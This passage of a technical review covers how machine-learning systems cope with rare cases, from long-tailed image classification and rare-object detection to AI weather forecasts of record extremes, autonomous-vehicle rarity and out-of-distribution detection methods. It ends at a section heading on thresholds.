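Improving the ranking requires better features, and the most effective tools for learning them are general ones. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the standard parts of network training for unbalanced data. They used small batches, so each update drew on few examples, and varied the training images by cropping, recolouring or mixing them. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. They then applied the same tuned routine to every competing method. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test sets after training with a $K$ of 100. CINIC-10 is another set of small photographs in ten classes.

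| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary training | 84.9 | 47.7 | 78.6 |
| with reweighting | 81.8 | 42.1 | 71.4 |
| with resampling | 82.1 | 42.8 | 72.1 |
| with MiSLAS, a two-stage method | 85.1 | 47.3 | 78.1 |
| with the group's best combination | 86.0 | 48.9 | 79.2 |

Reweighting and resampling lowered performance by between 3 and 7 points, and specialised methods raised it by about one point at most. The best combination included an extra training task that needs no labels and a technique that widens the margin around rare examples. These additions make it harder for a network to memorise its few rare images, so they address the scarcity of examples more than the position of the decision boundary.

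The comparison leaves out logit adjustment, so it doesn't show that tuned training makes every correction unnecessary. Logit adjustment would be easy to combine with tuned training, since the post-hoc version works on any trained network. On CIFAR-10, most methods, including ordinary training, did slightly worse at a $K$ of 50 than at 100, although the task should be easier at 50, so gaps of half a point deserve little trust.

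Methods that do well on these benchmarks may not do well elsewhere. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tested the methods on skin lesion photographs, eye scans and satellite images, and found that performance on these correlated only weakly with performance on CIFAR-10, at 0.19, 0.11 and 0.03.

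## How well are rare objects and extreme events detected in practice?

Results on rare objects and extreme events are uneven. The best object detectors now score as high on rare categories as on frequent ones, but a weather model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones never forecast the strongest ones at full strength.

### Rare objects

An object detector has to draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The standard long-tailed test is LVIS, which has about 100,000 images and 1,203 categories. The makers of LVIS chose the category frequencies to imitate the real world, according to *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025). A rare category has fewer than 10 training instances and a frequent one has more than 100, according to *FocusOVD* (2026). *LV-OSD* (2026) counts 405 frequent categories, 461 common ones and 337 rare ones.

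The usual score is average precision (AP), which combines a category's precision and recall over all thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. LVIS averages AP over the categories in each group, so a category with five training examples counts as much as one with thousands.

| AP on LVIS | Frequent | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DK-DETR, an older detector | 40.2 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 33.5 |
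| F-ViT with DeCLIP features | 36.5 | 35.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| ExDet, built on the row above | 38.2 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 38.0 |

The first row comes from the comparison in *LV-OSD*, which lists DK-DETR as trained on all LVIS categories. DK-DETR scores 18 points lower on rare categories than on frequent ones, as expected with a long-tailed training set. In the other two rows, from *ExDet* (2026), the gap is absent or slightly reversed. Both detectors in those rows use a larger network than DK-DETR, but size alone is unlikely to raise the rare score by 18 points while the frequent score falls by 2.

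This is stranger because the newer detectors train without boxes for rare categories. In the open-vocabulary version of LVIS, a detector trains only on the frequent and common categories and has to find the rare ones from their names. It can do this because it starts with features that CLIP, or a model derived from it, learned from captioned images. *VL-DINO* (2026) uses no LVIS training data at all. Its larger model scores 41.8 on rare categories and 40.2 overall. These figures aren't comparable with the table because they use a variant of AP that limits the number of detections per category instead of per image.

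The most likely explanation is that the "rare" categories are no longer rare in training. LVIS has few boxes around, say, a particular kitchen tool, but the web has plenty of captioned pictures of it. If so, pretraining has given networks many more than ten examples, rather than making them good at learning from ten. A direct test would remove a category's captions from the pretraining data and measure the detector again. The frequent and rare groups also contain different objects, so equal AP doesn't mean that they are equally difficult to detect.

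If that explanation is right, a pretrained model should still do badly on things that captions seldom mention. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found this. Counting how often a concept occurs in billions of captions is difficult because the same thing goes by several names, so the researchers had a language model list synonyms for each concept and counted the captions that contained any of them. The counts had a long tail in popular collections such as LAION. CLIP got 60–80% of ImageNet pictures right overall, but under 10% for more than ten concepts, including the night snake. ImageNet itself has about as many pictures of night snakes as of other animals, so the imbalance that mattered was in the captions. Chatbots and image generators of that time, such as GPT-4V and Stable Diffusion, often failed on the same concepts.

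A correlation between frequency and accuracy could have other causes, since seldom-mentioned animals may also be hard to tell apart. The paper's remedy gives better evidence that rarity itself lowers accuracy. It uses synonyms to retrieve pretraining examples for each concept, keeps a small, balanced set, and trains a simple classifier on it. This method outperformed the previous best of its kind while using 1/400 of the storage. The useful examples were already in the pretraining collection, so at least part of the problem was relative rarity, which rebalancing can correct.

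More recent detectors have a milder form of the same weakness. *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) adds a memory of example images that the detector can use when a category's name is not enough. It reached an AP of 47.7 on a smaller LVIS test set, with the gains concentrated on rare and common categories. This suggests that pretraining alone had not provided all the information the detector needed about rare objects.

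### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Researchers can delete a kind of event from an AI weather model's training data and see how its forecasts change, a test that object detection lacks. AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, and repeat the step to forecast days ahead. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the record.

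Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made gray swans artificially. They trained a model called FourCastNet on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | What the group removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, 25% of the data |
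| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Samples with such pressures in that basin only |
| No North Atlantic | Samples with such pressures in that basin only |

Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, and the 988 hPa cut removes roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale. The group trained each version from five random starting points, for 25 models in total. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which is roughly Category 5.

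For example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on the full dataset or with random data removed predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, and for five days none of their forecasts went below 980 hPa. The pattern was the same over all 20 storms. When a forecast began from a storm stronger than any in their training set, these models weakened it, as though returning it to the range they were trained on.

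The random-removal models rule out the smaller training set as the cause. Ordinary scores would not have revealed the failure, because all three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong cyclones. Paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The two single-basin versions did much better. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones forecast that every test storm there would intensify, and many forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, these models did about as well as the full models. The result surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned that Pacific storms stay weak. The models still lost some accuracy, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

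Reweighting and resampling could not have helped the models trained without strong cyclones, because their training data had no examples to reweight or resample. Another common suggestion is to build physical laws into the model. Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts obeyed a basic balance between wind and pressure that approximately holds in real cyclones. Near the storm's centre, forecasts from the models trained on the full data violated this balance about as badly as forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, so the violation doesn't explain why one version succeeded and the other failed.

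The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expected other AI models to share the limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test this expectation, and retraining a large model many times is expensive.

### Records in real weather

Real records provide a broader test, though a less controlled one. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record since 1979 for its calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each point on the map and each time separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's main single forecast, which is produced by solving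 equations for the atmosphere.

The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

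*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that inference. The three AI models each issue a single forecast and learn by minimising average error, which for squared error means predicting the mean of all plausible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The perfect forecast of the mean is then 38 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1 °C, so this forecast is on average 3.1 °C too low. On days above 42 °C, it is about 4.7 °C too low. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast of the mean is perfect.

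HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible future, which may be hot or mild. Because it doesn't average out extremes, testing only on days that turned out extreme favors it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. This result weakens the objection, but the test still compares a mean with a single run.

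The ranking of models can also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when checked against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES still led on the intensity of wind records with either dataset. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model the same way before scoring. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking changed little even at record thresholds.

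### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF has long run a physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, and AI versions now exist. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on land in 2022, against monthly records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score covers only the part of a forecast beyond the record but averages over all cases, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms.

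Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat IFS-ENS on temperature records, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three models improved on IFS-ENS by 16–19% at two days, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse.

For the same year, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google. Weather station observations confirmed the ranking.

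In the same comparison, a standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, as low as that of WeatherNext 2. Much of the original problem was therefore that the ensemble's range of forecasts was too narrow, which is easier to fix than errors in how the model simulates heatwaves. The AI ensembles still scored better overall. In forecasting three days ahead whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24%, while the statistical correction improved on it by 14%.

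A model can score better on record temperatures without better forecasting the records that occur. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. It assigned less probability to records that did not occur, which is useful, but forecast those that did about as badly as IFS-ENS. For temperatures more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, its score was 61% better, but its full forecasts of the events that occurred were 18% worse. There were only 28 such cases, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. By contrast, all four AI ensembles did better on the most extreme cold records that occurred.

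The newer models forecast the position of tropical cyclones very well, but their strength less well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better position forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, show that this weakness may be easy to fix. They added a simple correction to ECMWF's AI model, and its forecasts of maximum wind and minimum pressure became competitive with the best in operational use, from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the system in a few hours.

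These results supersede part of an otherwise careful review from November 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, physics-based models did better on the intensity of events, and results for heavy rain were mixed. They also favoured physics-based models for record-breaking events, but they excluded preprints, and almost all the studies of records they reviewed used models that issue a single forecast. Evidence from ensembles now favours AI for heat and cold records, while the question remains open for wind and the peak strength of storms.

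These results are compatible with the cyclone-removal experiment. A local weather record is usually not a global one, and the training data of a model trained on the whole globe may include similar weather from elsewhere. The results show that the ensembles can forecast weather that is new to a particular place, which is easier than forecasting weather unlike any in the training data.

### Driving and the curse of rarity

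Weather researchers have four decades of global data, and a model can learn something about the atmosphere from every hour of it. By contrast, Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that most driving data contains almost no information about how to avoid a crash, because the events that matter for safety are very rare and involve a great many variables, such as the road layout, the weather and the behaviour of everyone nearby. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), calls this problem the root cause of the "long-tail challenge", the seemingly endless supply of unlikely dangerous situations that remains after millions of test miles.

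A simplified calculation shows how rarity slows learning. Suppose a fraction $p$ of driving moments is informative, each of these pushes a parameter by the same amount $g$, and all other moments push it by nothing. Averaged over $n$ random moments, the expected push is $pg$. The random error in that average, relative to the push itself, is

$$\frac{g\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p\,g} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p\,n}}$$

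If one moment in a million is informative, estimating the training signal from a million moments gives an error as large as the signal, and reducing the error to a tenth of the signal takes 100 million moments. A typical training update uses far fewer than a million examples, so nearly all updates contain no informative moments, and the occasional exception contains a single event that may not resemble the next. Rarity also makes progress hard to measure, because bounding the rate of a rare failure takes an enormous number of miles of ordinary driving unless testing is accelerated.

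The weak point of the argument is the calculation's assumption that data arrives at random. Developers can search their recordings for near misses, or stage dangerous situations in simulation, and train on these events far more often than they occur. The 2022 version described autonomous vehicles as well below human drivers in safety, and in 2024 Liu and Feng still wrote that no highly automated vehicles were commercially available. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had enough vehicles on the road to recall nearly 4,000 of them (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The rarity of dangerous events has therefore not stopped deployment, though the recall itself concerned an unusual situation, in which some of the cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

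School buses are a better documented case. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator NHTSA documented Waymo robotaxis driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

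The curse of rarity only partly fits this case. Stopped school buses are a tiny share of what a car encounters, but they appear on every school day, and Waymo knew exactly which situation to look for. None of the reports attributes the fault to missing training examples. The case shows that identifying a rare situation and issuing a correction for it may not be enough.

### Related examples elsewhere in the data

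Whether a system copes with a rare case seems to depend less on how rare the case is locally than on whether the training data contains something related. The clearest natural example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) averaged rainfall over a 100 km square around the city. This average peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours in ERA5, while the highest value for the same area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model both forecast more than 50 mm.

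The group argues that the models learned from equally strong storms in other places, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai. The training data has many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some with more rain. When the group retrained the models on altered data, the results also supported translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. The night snake and kitchen tool examples fit this pattern too, if learning from captions counts as learning from another place.

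Related examples help only if they involve the same mechanism, not just similar values. In the cyclone-removal experiment, the training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall, but not on the rare sudden turns of storms such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The same distinction may explain this result, since the data contain thousands of paths similar to an ordinary one but few similar to a sudden turn.

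Having related examples in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. FuXi learned from the same reconstruction of past weather as GraphCast, but five days ahead it forecast less than 33 mm of rain for Dubai. Something in FuXi's design or training kept it from using the related examples in that data.

Sun and colleagues could look for storms similar to the Dubai storm because they already knew what had happened. A forecaster has to decide whether to trust the model before the event, and the model's output may not help. For Hurricane Lee, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted a moderate Category 3 storm. That forecast was ordinary for a hurricane and showed no visible uncertainty.

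## Can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

An OOD detector should give the kind of warning that the forecasts for Hurricane Lee lacked. The main families of detector measure different things, and each misses a particular kind of outlier. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input.

### Classifier confidence

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. If $p(c\mid x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, the score is

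$$1-\max_{c}\,p(c\mid x)$$

so an input looks suspicious when no class gets a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and describes their baseline as still hard to beat five years later.

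Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 give the top class a probability of 98.7%, and so do logits of 15, 10 and 10. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), also reflects their overall level:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{c}e^{\,s_c(x)/T}$$

With the constant $T$ set to 1, the two energies are −5.0 and −15.0, so the input with the smaller logits counts as more unusual.

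Neither score can detect a difference between inputs that leaves the logits unchanged. The last layer computes the logits as $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the list of features from the earlier layers and $W$ and $b$ are parameters. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) shows that adding any $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$ to the features leaves every logit, and therefore the energy, unchanged. A network with 512 features and 10 classes has at least 502 such independent directions. An outlier whose features differ from a normal input's only along those directions gets the same score as that input.

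A classifier can also be confident about an outlier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which label fits best, whereas the goal of detection is to determine whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate the two. In tests on ImageNet classifiers, striped textures got about the same confidence as ordinary photographs. Conversely, ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes got low confidence, and confidence scores separated them from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

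Training several networks and measuring how much they disagree is a popular refinement. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement comes from limited data, so it fades as the training set grows, even though outliers remain just as possible. When they enlarged the training set for a simple three-class model of this type, outlier detection got worse.

### Distance in feature space

Distance-based detectors work on the features directly, so they can register changes that leave the logits alone. The Mahalanobis detector runs the training images through the network and records their features. It computes the mean $\mu_c$ for each class, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those means. The score for a new input with features $h$ is

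$$\min_{c}\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the normal spread. Suppose one feature normally varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 0.1. Shifting the first feature by 1 then adds 1 to the squared distance, while shifting the second by 1 adds 100. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to individual training examples instead. Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the normal data in the smallest possible sphere. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Saei and Arashloo, 2026) combines this method with learned features.

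All of these methods depend on the network having learned features that set outliers apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which does not require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance.

Irrelevant features add noise to the distance, even when the right features are also present. For ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues restricted the distance to the feature directions that worked best for a given set of outliers, and AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the outliers to find those directions, and directions chosen for one outlier set made detection worse on others.

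### Density and reconstruction

A density model estimates $p(x)$, the density of normal data, and needs no classes. Using $-\log p(x)$ as the anomaly score seems to apply the definition of an anomaly directly.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with a density model called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of density model also gave house numbers higher density. The effect did not occur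 in reverse, when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

When data has many dimensions, inputs near the point of highest probability density can be very rare. For example, with 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about 32 units away from it. Some detectors therefore use a typicality test, which accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the average and rejects inputs whose log-density is too high or too low.

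Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, found a problem that remains even if the model knows $p(x)$ exactly. If $f$ is a reversible way of re-recording the data, the density changes according to

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$:

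| Density at | Recorded as $x$ | Recorded as $x^2$ | Recorded as $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| $x=1$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same two objects change places, although no information has been added or lost. In the middle column every value has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any of them. Le Lan and Dinh show that a conversion to uniform density exists for a very wide range of distributions, and that other conversions can impose almost any ranking. Density detectors can still work, but only if somebody has picked a representation in which low density marks the inputs they consider anomalous. That choice expresses prior knowledge about anomalies, and Le Lan and Dinh want people to state it openly.

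The ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of outliers, stays the same under re-recording because the stretching factor cancels. Li and colleagues point out that detection requires this ratio, and that $p(x)$ alone generally gives no information about it. They also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. When they replaced an accurate model of ImageNet features with increasingly crude ones, detection steadily improved.

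Reconstruction models score an input without computing a density. They compress the input, restore it as $\hat{x}$, and use the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ as the score. Training on normal inputs keeps their error low but doesn't guarantee a high error on other inputs. In the simplest version, the model fits a flat surface to the normal data and restores each input as the nearest point on that surface. An outlier on the surface has zero error, however far it is from the normal data.

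### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure adds a collection of sample outliers, $D_{\text{out}}$, to the training of the classifier. With $C$ classes, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log p(c\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all classes equal probability on the sample outliers, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and found that detection improved on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or condition, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs.

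A classifier can also have an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

How far sample outliers help with other outliers is easy to overestimate. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this for detectors fitted to the features of a finished network. The usual test fits a detector on half the images in an outlier set and scores it on the other half. Lee and Kang also fitted it on several outlier sets and scored it on one that it had never received. Their baseline used no outliers at all. The table shows AUROC in per cent for a linear detector on all the features:

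| | No outliers used | Same outlier set | New outlier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain came from recognising the particular data set. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector was worse than the baseline when the outliers were new. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set caused no such problem. The gap shrank as Lee and Kang added more outlier sets to the fit, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of sets, so a much broader collection might do better.

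### What is learnable in principle

There is also a proof that detection requires some knowledge of the outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 paper in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every combination of ordinary and outlier distributions under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if every combination is allowed.

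Overlap between the distributions of ordinary inputs and outliers is enough to cause the failure. The training data contains only ordinary inputs, so the algorithm has to return the same detector whether outliers will make up 1% or 99% of future inputs. To work in both cases, the detector would have to accept nearly all ordinary inputs and reject nearly all outliers, which it cannot do where the distributions overlap.

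Ruling out overlap does not rescue detection in general. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be an ordinary one that hasn't come up yet or an outlier. Fang and colleagues proved impossibility here for detectors of limited capacity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this to detectors of any kind, even when the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. They also worked out which further assumptions help:

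| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? | With a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between ordinary inputs and outliers | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs fill a region of limited size |
| A smooth density for either group | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
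| A convex region and a continuous distribution of ordinary inputs | Yes | No |

When a minimum distance $\tau$ separates outliers from ordinary inputs, the detector accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example. No outlier can be that close, so the detector never accepts one. At first it also rejects many ordinary inputs, but it rejects fewer as examples accumulate. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of measurements, so a positive answer in the table does not guarantee that the method will work on a realistic data set.

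Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this sort. If so, detection should work when outliers are clearly separated from ordinary inputs and get worse as the gap between them narrows.

### Near and far outliers

Benchmark results mostly fit that prediction. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, separates near outliers, which resemble the training classes, from far outliers, which look quite different. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the data sets in each group. The table shows results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) for EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. "Missed" is the share of outliers that are not flagged when the threshold flags 5% of ordinary images.

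| Outliers | Group | Missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | New set, very near | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures are optimistic, because each comes from the best of 21 detectors on that data set, and nobody can pick the best detector before knowing the outliers. The labels "near" and "far" are also rough. Textures is harder than NINCO here, perhaps partly because the full Textures set contains some images that belong to ImageNet classes. With the CIFAR-100 classifier in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), softmax confidence did slightly worse on far outliers (77.8%) than on near ones (80.3%). By contrast, a CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative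 Texts* (2026) did much better on Textures than on NINCO, with AUROCs of 96.7% and 84.2%.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". These images are so hard to detect because the original labellers mistook them for members of the classes. A much larger network helped only somewhat. The best detector on ResNet50 (26 million parameters) missed 80% of them, and the best on DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion) missed 64%.

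Detectors can fail on data other than photographs. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, every detector that did not use labelled outliers had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance (50%) across 264 settings. Classifiers trained on labelled outliers averaged only 54%.

Li and colleagues conclude from such failures that using a classifier trained only on ordinary data for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed". That seems too strong as practical advice. A score that measures something slightly different from whether an input is OOD can still be useful when the two usually agree, as they do for plants among ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pretraining helps.

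Rozumnyi and colleagues tested image-text models, which compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flag it if the other names match better. The best model missed 51% of Fi-ImageNet-1k with a list of similar things that a language model had suggested for each class. When the researchers supplied the names of the actual outliers, it missed 6%. The features therefore contained the information needed to separate these images, although the cat and dog example might suggest otherwise, and this further qualifies the argument. But the detector could use that information only when it was given the outliers' names in advance, which supports the rest of Li and colleagues' case.

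### AUROC or precision-recall?

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare outliers are, and people disagree about whether that is a strength. The main alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A random detector's AUPRC equals the base rate, so Hendrycks and Gimpel listed the base rate beside their results. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves for unbalanced data, and many people now treat this as a rule.

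McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the rule. They show mathematically that the two measures value corrections of a model's mistakes differently, and that AUPRC is not better in general when classes are unbalanced. A small example makes the difference visible. Suppose a detector ranks 100 inputs, of which one is a real event:

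| Position of the event | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | 100% |
| 2nd | 99.0% | 50% |
| 50th | 50.5% | 2.00% |
| 51st | 49.5% | 1.96% |

Moving the event up one place always adds about one point to AUROC, but it adds 50 points to AUPRC at the top of the list and almost nothing in the middle. AUPRC therefore suits an investigator who can check only the top few cases better than a hospital trying to stop overlooking patients with middling risk scores. McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can widen disparities between groups by favouring improvements for those in which the event is more common.

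Precision-based measures also depend on the base rate of anomalies in the test set. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found recordings in which a single labelled anomaly made up more than half of the test data, whereas in most real settings the chance of an anomaly is barely above zero. A detector's precision on such a recording is a poor guide to its precision in use.

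### When a threshold meets new data

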